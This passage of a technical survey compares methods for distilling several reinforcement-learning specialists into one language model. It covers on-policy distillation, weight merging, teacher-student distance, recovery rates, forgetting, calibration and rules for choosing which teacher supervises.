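| Shared checkpoint | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Separate specialists | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Training on specialists' answers | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| On-policy distillation (λ = 1) | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| On-policy distillation (λ = 1.25) | 47.7 | 62.0 |

In separate runs with one specialist, distillation with λ = 1.25 also beat giving the mathematics specialist another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A λ of 1.5 could make training unstable. Answers grew longer as λ increased, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

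### Teachers of the same origin

Ma and colleagues tested whether a stronger mathematics model would make a better teacher than their own mathematics specialist. They replaced the specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that did not come from the student's checkpoint, and changed nothing else.

| Mathematics teacher | Scoring | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
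| Own specialist | Single token | 91.0 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 93.7 |
| Own specialist | Top 64 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 93.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Single token | −14.6 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Top 64 | −531.5 | 74.6 | 100.0 | −119.0 |

With the larger teacher, the student became slightly worse at mathematics than before any distillation. With top-64 scoring, training collapsed after about 18 updates and mathematics accuracy fell below 1%. Mathematics alone accounts for the average normalised score of −119.0%. Software engineering was unaffected, and instruction following got worse only in the top-64 run.

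Ma and colleagues propose an explanation that begins with the distance between the models. At the start, the reverse KL per token was about 0.19 nats for the external teacher and 0.04 for their own specialist. The student kept writing text to which the external teacher assigned low probability, so most of the signals the student received were negative. A negative signal pushes the student away from a token without indicating a better one. In the single-token run, the entropy of the student's choices fell from 0.30 to 0.21 as it favoured fewer options.

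Song and Zheng make a related point about where the probability goes. When an update suppresses a token, the scores of the others rise in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them, so a token the teacher prefers gains little if the student considers it very unlikely. Song and Zheng describe this for single-token signals, but reverse KL has a similar weakness even with the full vocabulary. One gradient step changes the student's score for token v in proportion to q(v) [KL(q ‖ p) − ln(q(v)/p(v))]. For forward KL, the change is p(v) − q(v). Here is an example with invented probabilities:

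| Token | Student | Teacher | Change, reverse KL | Change, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.60 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.10 | +0.16 | −0.19 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.80 | +0.06 | +0.79 |

The teacher gives C a much higher probability than the other options, but the reverse-KL step raises B the most, even though the student already gives B a higher probability than the teacher does. In this small example, enough steps would move the student to C. In a real model, each step also changes the text the student writes next, and the student may not reach C. A specialist that started as a copy of the student rarely differs from it this much.

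The replacement test used only one external teacher, which differed from the specialist in size and training as well as origin. The test also doesn't show why top-64 scoring did so much worse. The cap on the single-token signal may have slowed the damage in that run.

Other experiments support the general idea. Yang and colleagues trained a student with their own mathematics specialist, which scored 46.0, and the student reached 46.5. When the same student trained on the same problems with a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7, it reached only 42.6. Li and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers of similar ability. One was produced by further reinforcement learning on the student, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The other was a slightly better 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the student did not improve.

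Li and colleagues then made the 1.5-billion-parameter specialist the student and the 7-billion-parameter model its teacher. The teacher scored slightly higher, but the student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. A teacher with a higher test score evidently doesn't always give useful token-by-token feedback. They conclude that the teacher must have learned something the student hasn't and must also reason in a compatible way. They measure compatibility by the share of the two models' most likely tokens that match. This overlap rose from 72% to 91% in a successful run but hardly changed in the failed one.

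A student can still learn from a teacher with a different origin. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B. The student reached 99.3% of its teacher's score on tests similar to the training problems, but on harder tests it ended 3.7% below its starting score. Alibaba had already used larger Qwen3 models as teachers for its smaller ones, so this pair was probably more compatible than most.

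A shared origin is not always enough either. The six specialists in Liang and colleagues' main experiment came from one checkpoint, but went through large-scale training on example answers before reinforcement learning. By the end, the student shared 69% to 86% of its 32 most likely tokens with them, depending on the domain. A plain version of MOPD recovered only 30.0% of their gains.

Success seems to depend on how closely the teacher and student agree on the student's own text, and a developer can improve that agreement. Liang and colleagues started the student from an average of the checkpoint's and the specialists' weights, which raised the overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues used a teacher that came from the same family as the student but reasoned differently, and first trained the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers. On-policy distillation then worked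 much better than without this preparation, and the difference lasted to the end of training.

### A second round

The combined model can become the shared checkpoint for new specialists. Ma and colleagues tried this once, training new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the first combined model and distilling them back into it. They left software engineering out of this second round.

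| Recovery rate (%) | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First combined model | 91.0 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 93.7 |
| Second specialists | 107.3 | 106.8 | (not retrained) | 103.0 |
| Second combined model | 99.5 | 102.8 | 93.5 | 98.6 |

In all these rates, 100% means matching the first round's specialists. The average rose from 93.7% to 98.6%, so a model made by distillation can still improve through reinforcement learning and pass on some of the improvement. The model solved only one fewer software engineering task out of 500, even though no teacher was used to preserve that skill.

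The second round was less efficient than the first. The student kept about 52% of the new specialists' gains in mathematics and about 65% in instruction following. These gains were only 1.5 and 2.7 points on the tests, so the percentages are imprecise. One of the two mathematics scores fell from 65.3 to 64.9.

One extra round can't show what many rounds would do. The two results would fit steady progress, a plateau just above the first specialists, or a slow loss in domains that no longer have a teacher. There is also no comparison with a single round in which the first specialists trained for longer. Small changes that the tests don't measure, including changes in disposition, could build up over many rounds, because each round's specialists start from the previous student.

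A shorter second round of training can improve a combined model where it is weak, but may make it worse in other areas. Liang and colleagues averaged their combined model's weights with those of the specialists it lagged furthest behind, then ran ten more updates. The recovery rate rose from 91.3% to 97.0%. General reasoning improved from 76.8 to 78.9, but business understanding fell from 81.7 to 80.9 and domain reasoning from 69.7 to 68.8.

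Training can also alternate between specialising the models and combining them. Song and Zheng describe CoPD, a method in which each specialist periodically learns from the others on its own answers and then returns to reinforcement learning. As in Distral, the specialists influence one another before they have finished learning.

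## How much of the specialists' ability survives: controlled comparisons

Ma and colleagues found that MOPD recovered 93.7% of their specialists' gains and beat every alternative. Other groups have since run similar comparisons, giving every method the same specialists. Plain MOPD recovered 30% of the gains in one experiment and 127% in another, and methods that used much less compute sometimes did equally well. The results may vary this much because some specialists stay close to the checkpoint they came from, while others move far from it.

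### Specialists that stay close

The strongest evidence for the methods that need less compute comes from *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, by Xie, Friedman and colleagues at Apple and Duke University. They started with four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train two sets of three specialists from each. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered three tasks that take many turns: database queries, online shopping and household chores in a text-based simulation.

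One experiment compared MOPD with three methods that use recordings of the specialists' answers. In the first, the student learned to predict the recorded text. In the second, it learned to match the specialist's probabilities on that text. The third was a hybrid in which the student wrote each reply itself but the earlier turns came from the recording, so no simulator had to run during training. With the largest model, all four methods recovered between 96.9% and 99.3% of the specialists' gains. For every model and set of specialists, the best and worst methods were within 4.6 points of each other, and no method was consistently best.

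Xie and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared MOPD with badly tuned alternatives. With their largest model, changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) changed the validation score of training on recorded text by up to 11.3 points. The best rate was about five times higher for the off-policy methods than for the on-policy ones, so using the same rate for both puts one group at a disadvantage. Keeping only the correct recorded answers raised the recovery rate by 6.5 to 7 points for training on recorded text and by at most 1.6 points for MOPD.

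They then reran four published experiments with these improvements. The experiment in the first row of the table combines several specialists, and the others distil one larger teacher into a smaller student.

| Task | Recorded answers, published | Recorded answers, tuned | On-policy, published | On-policy, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and instructions | 25.7 | 32.1 | 31.2 | 32.6 |
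| School arithmetic | 18.7 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| Household chores | 28.8 | 75.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 45.0 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 54.7 |

On-policy distillation stayed ahead in all four reruns, but by only 0.1 to 2.8 points. In three of them, the researchers tuned on the same benchmarks they reported, so the absolute scores are probably a little too high.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar results. Let L be the total KL over a whole answer, either the forward KL on the specialist's answers or the reverse KL on the student's, whichever is smaller. Xie and colleagues prove that the student's success rate differs from the specialist's by at most

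√(L / 2).

If L is 0.02 nats, the success rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. Unlike the T²ε result for imitation, the bound has no extra factor for length, but L is a sum over tokens, so it still tends to grow with the length of the answer. Above 2 nats the bound is useless because it exceeds 100 points, the largest possible difference between two success rates. The paper also proves that if the two models' probabilities for every token are within a factor c of each other, forward and reverse KL at that position are within a factor c too, so the two losses are nearly equal when the specialist is close to the student.

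### What the experts cost

In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared MOPD with merging and joint training. They trained five specialists, again by reinforcement learning alone, in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and software tool use. The table gives recovery rates calculated from the paper's average scores, and total computing time relative to training the five specialists.

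| Method | Recovery, 4 billion parameters (%) | Recovery, 8 billion parameters (%) | Relative total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 97 | 99 | 1.00 |
| Joint training | 77 | 107 | 0.58–0.67 |
| MOPD | 91 | 95 | 1.14–1.19 |

MOPD took the longest of the methods when specialist training is included, although the distillation itself took less than a fifth as long as that training. Joint training took the least time and, for the larger model, gave the best results. The comparison is different for a developer who already has the specialists, because merging them takes minutes.

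Distillation on recorded answers may also take much less compute than MOPD. With their largest model and the mixed specialists, Xie and colleagues used 383 GPU-hours for MOPD and 26 for training on recorded answers. For the many-turn tasks, the figures were 416 and 18. These figures exclude the compute for recording the answers, which a developer can record once and reuse in many training runs. Merging also takes more work than it appears to, because developers have to test different factors for the task vectors. Xie and colleagues tried 64 configurations for one of the small models.

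MOPD did have an advantage in Wu and colleagues' experiment that doesn't show in the averages. On a hard test of instruction following, training the specialist had raised the smaller model's score from 30.3 to 49.0. MOPD reached 47.3, merging 41.0 and joint training 39.8. To explain the difference, the researchers measured the similarity between the task vectors' directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between mathematics and science was low, at 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.05 in the larger one, but every pair that included instruction following or tool use was within 0.0023 of 0.

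The merge multiplied every task vector by 0.6. The science and coding vectors also improve reasoning, so they could make up for this reduction in mathematics. They did not do the same for instruction following, where merging kept 57% of the gain in the smaller model and 66% in the larger one, close to the 60% that the scaling would suggest.

### Starting from a merge

Merging and MOPD also work together, in a combination that Chang and colleagues call Uni-MOPD. Their five specialists answer questions about science problems, everyday pictures, documents, computer screens and physical spaces, and they tested them on 19 benchmarks. The student starts as an equal merge of the specialists, with each task vector multiplied by 0.2. This merge scored 67.6 before any distillation, compared with 58.1 for the original checkpoint. MOPD needed 200 updates to reach 67.7 when it started from the original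 checkpoint instead.

Fifty training updates to the merged model closed 67% of its remaining gap to the best specialist in each domain. Open-MOPD, an earlier method that rebalances training between domains, closed 27% from the same starting point. The source of the training text did affect the result here. Training on fixed answers written by the teachers raised the merged model's score to 68.6, while training on text the model wrote itself (on-policy training) raised it to 69.8.

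A better merge did not lead to a better final model. Chang and colleagues made nine merges with factors fitted to the teachers' outputs. Before distillation, the merges' scores spanned 3.1 points. After 50 updates they spanned 1.1 points, and the best one matched the equal merge. More training didn't help either. The loss kept falling until update 200, but the score stayed between 69.4 and 69.7.

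The merge's strong start may be partly due to the particular specialists used. Two of them had started from models trained on several domains, and the document specialist alone averaged 68.4 across all five domains, more than the merge. The researchers therefore repeated the test with four narrower specialists. After 100 updates, the model that started from the merge still scored 1.4 points higher than the one that started from the strongest single specialist.

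In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that merging their specialists once before MOPD still left almost half of the specialists' gains unrecovered. They started from a 4-billion-parameter model and trained specialists in medicine, law and tool use on example answers, and specialists in finance and instruction following by reinforcement learning. MOPD alone recovered 42.8% of the gains on average, and merging the specialists with equal weights before MOPD recovered 53.8%.

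The IM-MOPD method keeps merging during distillation. Every 25 updates, it measures how much of each specialist's gain the student has recovered on a validation set. If the student has recovered 60% or less in a domain, it adds 0.3 times that specialist's task vector to the student. This brought the average to 86.9%. Adding the same total amount at the beginning gave 79.0%, and adding it after plain MOPD finished gave only 23.3%.

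A student's initial test score was a poor guide to how much it would learn. In tool use, a student given some training on the specialists' answers started ahead of a merged student, but the merged student finished ahead. Kim and colleagues also had the specialists complete answers that the students had begun. The specialists did better when continuing the merged student's answers, even where the merged student did no better on its own. Perhaps a merged student makes mistakes that the specialists can recover from.

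### Six specialists that had drifted

Liang and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter model and six specialists, each trained at large scale on example answers before reinforcement learning. Every method that involved training used the same pool of prompts and the same number of updates.

| Method | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Training on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7 |
| Matching their probabilities on recorded answers | 24.2 |
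| Plain MOPD | 30.0 |
| Best merge | 42.3 |
| D³-MOPD | 65.9 |
| Open-MOPD | 69.2 |
| IM-MOPD | 79.8 |
| Branch and Consolidate, main stage | 91.3 |
| Branch and Consolidate, with refinement | 97.0 |

The Branch and Consolidate recipe starts the student from the averaged weights of the original checkpoint and all six specialists, which brings it closer to its teachers. The averaged model is mediocre, and worse than the checkpoint at general reasoning and at business tasks that require tools. When the student started from the checkpoint instead, the main stage recovered 71.4%.

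The student trains on prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the original checkpoint does not. With random prompts, it matched its teachers more closely but recovered only 77.4%, probably because the models already agreed on most of those prompts. After the first quarter of training, the student repeats prompts it has failed until it solves them. Without this repetition, it recovered 85.3%.

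The recipe gives every specialist equal weight in the loss by averaging within each answer, then over each specialist's answers, then over the specialists. A plain average over all tokens gives more weight to specialists whose domains need long answers. General reasoning answers averaged 5,500 tokens and perception answers 1,100, so with equal numbers of prompts, general reasoning would have five times the influence. Using the plain average cut recovery to 60.7%. In that run, business tasks with tools had the largest share of the loss, but the student still became worse at them than the checkpoint.

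At each position, the loss compares the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and pools all other tokens into one extra token. Removing the pool cut recovery to 74.3%, and scoring only the token the student wrote cut it to 72.6%. Chang and colleagues also found single-token scoring worse when training started from a merged model. It gained 0.5 points, while methods that score more tokens gained 1.7 to 2.0. Forward KL had the lowest recovery in Liang and colleagues' tests, at 44.6%. They report that it made the student spread its probability over too many options.

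The recipe also has a seventh teacher, a frozen copy of the merged checkpoint that the student started from. This self-teacher supervises prompts that the checkpoint could already solve, which make up about a sixth of the new prompts in each batch. It is meant to keep the student close to its starting point, so that learning from the specialists doesn't overwrite what already works. The KL between the student and the frozen copy levelled off at about 0.12. Without the self-teacher, this KL rose above 0.3, recovery fell to 60.8%, and general reasoning dropped to 73.1, below the checkpoint's 75.3. Doubling the self-teacher's weight also lowered recovery, by 9 points.

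The last stage is the short second round of training described earlier, which is meant to improve domains that still lag. On the validation set, general reasoning was the only domain where the student had recovered less than half of the specialist's gain. Averaging the general reasoning specialist's weights into the student moved it away from the domain reasoning specialist, so both specialists served as teachers in this round. A frozen copy of the student from the end of the main stage, before this averaging, supervised the other four domains. Leaving out the domain reasoning specialist gave a recovery rate of 85.0%, and using all six specialists as teachers gave 88.0%. Both are lower than the 91.3% before refinement, so a poor choice of teachers in this round can reduce recovery.

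These percentages make the differences look somewhat larger than they are. The specialists scored on average only 3.57 benchmark points higher than the checkpoint, so one percentage point of recovery is less than 0.04 benchmark points. Removing the self-teacher lowered the score by about 1.1 benchmark points, and removing the repeated prompts lowered it by about 0.2, which could easily be noise. Many of the benchmarks are also internal to the company.

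In a second test, Liang and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' public models and data, and report a recovery rate of 97.5% for their own recipe and 94.1% for IM-MOPD. Their rate for IM-MOPD is higher than the 86.9% Kim and colleagues report, mainly because Liang and colleagues add up the gains across all five domains before calculating the rate. Almost half of that total comes from tool use, where both methods beat the specialist. Averaging the five domains' rates instead gives about 91% for the recipe and about 86% for IM-MOPD.

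### Whether distance explains the disagreement

In an experiment with robots, by contrast, the student slightly outperformed the specialists' average. *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Dao et al., 2026) trained one specialist to control a robot arm at a table and another to control a mobile robot in a kitchen. Both are language models that take camera images as input and choose which tool to use next. After first training on examples from both settings, the student succeeded at 49.4% of tasks. MOPD raised its success rate to 58.9%, compared with the specialists' average of 56.9%.

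The table compares recovery rates across the experiments for merging alone, for the best off-policy method where an experiment tested more than one, and for MOPD without a merged start.

| Experiment | Specialists' training | Merging (%) | Off-policy (%) | Plain MOPD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, largest model, mixed tasks | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Wu and colleagues, larger model | Reinforcement learning | 99 | – | 95 |
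| Chang and colleagues, 50 updates | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 74 | – | 66 |
| Liang and colleagues, six specialists | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 42 | 24 | 30 |
| Liang and colleagues, public models | Either examples or reinforcement learning | 26 | 52 | 71 |
| Liu, Dao and colleagues | Examples, then reinforcement learning | −28 | 37 | 127 |

The merging results fit the distance explanation well. Specialists trained only by reinforcement learning tend to stay close to their checkpoint, and merging them recovered nearly all of their ability. Merging did much worse when specialists had also trained on examples. Model size also mattered in Xie and colleagues' experiments, where merging recovered 99.0% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 87.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Longer training can also help, depending on the merging method. *Are we Merging the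 Right Models?* (2026) reports that plain averaging works best with specialists that stopped training at or before their best validation score. TIES, which keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts over their sign, worked best with specialists trained two to five times as long as it took to reach that score. TIES was also the best method for merging Liang and colleagues' six drifted specialists.

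MOPD fits this pattern less well because its student outperformed the specialists in the robot experiment, even though they had trained heavily on examples. The student had also trained on examples from both settings, so it was probably closer to its teachers than a fresh checkpoint would have been.

Kim and colleagues' five specialists are a better test because they all taught the same student. Liang and colleagues measured how many of the 32 most likely tokens each specialist shared with the student at the start. Both teams ran plain MOPD.

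| Specialist | Training | Shared tokens (%) | Recovery, Kim and colleagues (%) | Recovery, Liang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Examples | 66.2 | −4 | −21 |
| Law | Examples | 68.7 | 25 | 18 |
| Tool use | Examples | 69.2 | 4 | 77 |
| Instruction following | Reinforcement learning | 76.9 | 93 | 98 |
| Finance | Reinforcement learning | 84.1 | 96 | 93 |

The two close specialists passed on nearly all of their ability, while the medicine and law specialists passed on little or none. With the same tool-use specialist, however, the result was 4% for Kim and colleagues and 77% for Liang and colleagues. The main reason is probably that Kim and colleagues used the policy-gradient form, while Liang and colleagues scored 32 tokens and a pooled remainder. A distant teacher may therefore still be useful if the student receives more of the teacher's probabilities.

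The distance between teacher and student also doesn't explain why off-policy distillation did so badly with the six drifted specialists. Xie and colleagues gave their 1.7-billion-parameter student 8-billion-parameter teachers instead, which presumably differed from it much more than the original teachers did. On the many-turn tasks, the recovery rate of MOPD, which trains on-policy, fell from 96.8% to 73.3%, while off-policy training on recorded text still recovered 99.3%.

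Liang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every trained method. The best rates Xie and colleagues found for training on recorded text were 2 to 20 times higher, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Liu, Dao and colleagues gave the off-policy student one pass over the recorded answers, compared with five in Xie and colleagues' study. On the longest robot tasks, that student succeeded 29.0% of the time, slightly less often than before this training, while the MOPD student succeeded 41.5% of the time. Exposure bias would produce this result, but too little training might also produce it.

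So distance probably accounts for most of the differences in merging and some of those in MOPD. It is still unclear whether on-policy training is worth the compute when the specialists are distant. Settling this would require varying the distance and tuning each method separately.

### Skills that no teacher covers

A recovery rate covers only the domains that have a specialist, but distillation can also lower scores in other domains. Xie and colleagues tested each combined model on tasks outside its teachers' domains. Averaged over their four models and two sets of specialists, scores on these tasks fell by 3.6 points after training on recorded text, 4.0 after matching probabilities on it, 2.5 after MOPD, 2.7 after merging and 1.1 after joint training. For example, the largest model scored 27.1 on a mathematics competition before learning the three many-turn tasks, 19.0 after learning them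 by matching probabilities on recorded text, and 26.9 after learning them through MOPD.

The larger teachers made this much worse. Training on recorded text recovered 99.3% of their gains but lowered scores on other tasks by 14.8 points. MOPD recovered only 73.3% but lost 3.3 points elsewhere. A developer who looked only at the recovery rate would choose the model trained on recorded text, which might well be the worse one.

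This kind of damage doesn't always occur. Wu and colleagues tested their smaller model on factual questions and on reasoning over documents of about 100,000 tokens, neither of which was part of its training. With each of their three methods, the model scored at least as high as the original on both.

Liang and colleagues took the idea of a self-teacher from NVIDIA, which used one for areas that no specialist covered. Their self-teacher instead uses prompts from the same six domains as the specialists' prompts, and the benchmarks also come from those domains. The results therefore show that it protects skills within the taught domains, but it is unknown whether it also protects anything outside them.

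### Variety, habits and calibration

A combined model could match its specialists' average scores and still find fewer kinds of solution. Researchers often check this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts already has a pass@32 of 97%, so tripling its single-attempt score to 30% can raise pass@32 by only 3 points.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern on two mathematics competitions. With one attempt per problem, the specialist and the three combined models beat the original model by 4.5 to 6.9 points. With 32 attempts, none of the combined models was distinguishably better than the original. Combining the specialists made correct answers more frequent but neither expanded nor reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The specialists had all been trained by reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint,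 so they may have had no new solutions to pass on. Specialists trained on other people's worked examples might give a different result.

Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are at each token, and distillation can raise or lower it. In Ma and colleagues' test with an external teacher, the student's entropy fell. When Liang and colleagues scored only the token the student had written, entropy rose from about 0.5 to 0.65 and the student did worse, so more variety is not always an improvement.

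Models with similar scores can also behave differently. In Xie and colleagues' largest model, distillation shortened answers by 23% to 29% on the mixed tasks and lengthened them by 22% to 67% on the many-turn tasks. MOPD changed the length most in both cases, though all the methods recovered about the same share of the gains.

In the robot experiment, the student gave up more often after distillation. Each model could end a task voluntarily or continue until it ran out of turns. The table-top specialist ended 13.4% of its failed attempts voluntarily. The MOPD student gave up in 6.8% of all attempts, or about a quarter of its failures, compared with 1.0% of all attempts before distillation. Liu, Dao and colleagues note that it usually stopped late, after several failures, so giving up was often sensible. The change, which success rates alone would not show, is still a small example of a general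 tendency passing from teacher to student along with a skill and becoming stronger.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The benchmarks in these comparisons are scored only on whether answers are right, so they don't measure whether calibration survives distillation. In theory, a student that copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would be as well calibrated as the teacher.

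Filtering the recorded answers changes what the student learns. Xie and colleagues point out that the student then learns how the teacher behaves when it succeeds. If a specialist solves a problem 60% of the time, filtering keeps only the successes, so a student that learned perfectly from them would be right every time. A real student may learn to sound that certain without becoming as accurate. Measuring confidence before and after distillation would show whether this happens, and would take little effort.

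### Facts the student never knew

On-policy distillation has particular difficulty teaching new facts because it does little to raise the probability of tokens that the student is very unlikely to produce. If a student gives a drug's name a probability of one in a million, it will almost never write it. For comparison, the public test of Branch and Consolidate used 12,800 answers in total (100 updates of 128 answers each). Song and Zheng describe methods that address this problem by adding forward KL, or the teacher's top choices, at selected positions.

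The loss can be large, as it was for the medical specialist. Training on examples had raised its score on a medical exam from 69.5 to 80.7. With plain MOPD, the student scored 69.1 in Kim and colleagues' experiment and 67.2 in Liang and colleagues'. IM-MOPD reached 76.6, and the full Branch and Consolidate recipe reached 77.3. The recipe therefore recovered about 70% of the medical specialist's gain, compared with 97.5% overall. Both methods add some of the specialist's weights directly to the student, which may transfer facts without the student having to write them first.

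The factual questions in Wu and colleagues' study test whether a model keeps facts it already had, so they don't bear on this. The medical exam isn't a clean test either. Its questions are multiple choice, so a student can get one wrong because it lacks a fact or because it reasons differently from its teacher, and the scores don't show which.

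## Experiments on conflicts between teachers

Training a student on several specialists can go wrong in three ways. The wrong specialist may supervise an answer, one specialist may influence the shared weights too much, or an update that improves the student in one domain may make it worse in another. The methods in this section all date from July 2026 or later, so few independent tests of them exist yet.

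### Which teacher should supervise

MOPD normally picks the teacher by the prompt's domain label, but even the specialist that is best on average in a domain can be wrong on a particular question. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with specialists in chemistry, materials science and physics. The specialist in a question's subject was right on 52.9% of the training questions, while at least one of the three was right on 65.7%. On physics questions, the chemistry specialist was more accurate than the physics specialist.

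The MT-SDPO method lets a specialist supervise the student on a question only if the specialist can answer it correctly. Before training, every specialist answers every question and a program checks the answers against a key. During training, the student makes eight attempts at each question, and the eligible specialists write short critiques of the wrong ones. A slowly updated copy of the student reads these critiques, plus one of the student's correct attempts if there is one. The student then learns to match this copy's probabilities. The specialists therefore influence the student through written critiques, whereas in ordinary MOPD they influence it through their own probabilities.

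He and colleagues tested this on five students that had already trained on all three subjects together. The table gives average accuracy across the subjects.

| Student | Before | No outside teachers | Routing by subject | Verified teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.4 | 49.0 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
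| OLMo-3-7B | 56.4 | 54.3 | 59.9 | 62.0 |

MT-SDPO improved two students and made the other three worse. The test had only 79 questions per subject, so small differences mean little. With Qwen3-8B, most of the gain came in chemistry, the student's weakest subject, where accuracy rose from 49.3% to 67.9%.

The researchers also tried intermediate versions with Qwen3-8B. Checking the matching specialist's answers raised the average from 64.2% to 65.1%. Allowing one correct specialist from any subject raised it to 66.1%, and using all the correct ones raised it to 67.1%. Using all three specialists without checking their answers gave 60.6%, which is worse than no further training. Checking answers clearly helps here, but it requires questions with an answer key. The program also does not check the specialist's critique, which can be bad even if the specialist guessed a multiple-choice answer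 correctly.

TrustMOPD, Sun and colleagues' method, needs neither an answer key nor domain labels. It assumes that a specialist is most reliable where its training changed it most. At each position in the student's answer, the method computes ln(p_k(v) / p_ref(v)) for every token v, where p_k is specialist k's probability and p_ref the shared checkpoint's. It subtracts the average over the vocabulary and takes the length of the resulting vector, ρ_k. The specialist's weight is then proportional to

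(ρ_k / μ_k)^γ,

where μ_k is the specialist's average ρ on a sample of prompts. Setting γ above 1 concentrates the weight on the specialists with the highest scores.

Dividing by μ_k matters because some specialists changed more than others regardless of the prompt. On mathematics prompts, the average ρ was 6.33 for the code specialist and only 4.08 for the mathematics specialist. As an invented example, suppose the code specialist's overall average were 6, the mathematics specialist's were 3, and γ were 4. Their scores would be 1.06 and 1.36, and with no third teacher, the mathematics specialist would get 73% of the weight.

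When trained on prompts that each required one skill, the student scored 30.0 with TrustMOPD and 30.2 with routing by label, a difference well within the variation between runs. On a second set, where most prompts combined two skills and had no single correct label, it scored 30.4 with TrustMOPD and 28.0 with the best alternative. Sun and colleagues calculate that TrustMOPD closed 91.5% of the gap to the specialists on the first set and 98.0% on the second. However, the benchmarks tested mathematics, code and instruction following separately, so they don't show whether the student got better at combining skills. Large changes from training also aren't always improvements. If a specialist became wordier as well as better at mathematics, TrustMOPD could give it more weight for either reason.

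ExpertAlign, the most successful rule in *MOPD-Router* (2026), also uses the direction of the change. For the student's 16 most likely tokens, it compares how training changed the specialist's log-probabilities with how the specialist would change the student's. The specialist supervises the position only if the two sets of changes have a positive cosine similarity, meaning they point in broadly the same direction.

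For example, suppose only two tokens are possible and training raised a specialist's probability for the first from 0.2 to 0.5. If the student gives that token 0.3, imitating the specialist would raise it, so ExpertAlign uses the specialist. If the student gives it 0.6, imitating the specialist would lower it, which is the opposite of what the specialist's training did, so ExpertAlign ignores the specialist. The student is therefore not pulled back after it has gone further than the specialist, which may help it outperform its teachers.

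With chat and mathematics prompts that had no domain labels, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 53.8 with ExpertAlign, above the specialists' 52.1. It scored 47.9 when all specialists had equal weight and 48.1 when more confident specialists had more weight. Confidence was therefore a poor guide here, as it can be for image classifiers with different classes. On labelled prompts, ExpertAlign beat ordinary routing by 3.95 points. TrustMOPD only matched routing, but the two experiments used different specialists and data, so they don't show which rule is better. Both rules require every specialist to score every answer, while routing by label requires only one.

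### How much each teacher should count

Even if every answer goes to the right teacher, some teachers may hardly affect the student. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this with a 3-billion-parameter student and three specialists. The recovery rates in the table are calculated from their published scores.

| | Mathematics | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
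| Share of prompts | 39.8% | 39.8% | 20.3% |
| Average answer length (tokens) | about 10,500 | about 10,500 | 409 |
| Share of supervised tokens | 49.7% | 49.3% | 0.99% |
| Recovery rate, plain MOPD | 53% | 40% | 23% |

Short answers had very little weight, as in Liang and colleagues' test of a plain average over tokens. Fixing this by adding instruction-following prompts would be impractical, because the domain would need about 34 times as many to supply a third of the tokens.

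Gao and colleagues instead multiply each domain's loss by its target share divided by its actual share. For instruction following, this is roughly 0.333 / 0.0099, or 34. They then give more weight to domains where the student still differs most from its teacher. When they tried the reverse, the weight on instruction following kept growing as the student learned it, and training collapsed after 74 steps. When the student makes several updates from one batch of answers, they also recalculate its probabilities before each update so that the feedback isn't out of date.

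With all three changes, the recovery rate rose from 35.6% to 83.4%. But the final version also used larger batches, and plain MOPD recovered 54% with those batches, so the three changes account for about three-fifths of the improvement. In *MOPD-Router*'s tests on the unlabelled prompts, Open-MOPD scored 2.3 points lower than standard MOPD with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 0.7 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter one.

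Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite problem in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*. They trained students with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and instruction following again supplied about 1% of the tokens. But at the start of training, it supplied 94% of the 4-billion-parameter student's combined gradient, which determines how the weights change.

They attribute this partly to the spread of the specialists' token-by-token feedback. Its standard deviation in instruction following was 2.3 to 4.4 times that of all domains together. In mathematics, it was only about half as large. Their method, DN-MOPD, multiplies each domain's feedback by

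w_d = σ_all / σ_d,

where σ_d is the standard deviation in domain d and σ_all the one for the whole batch. They keep w_d between 0.25 and 4. In practice, instruction following was usually at the lower limit, and the multiplier for mathematics was between about 1.5 and 2.1.

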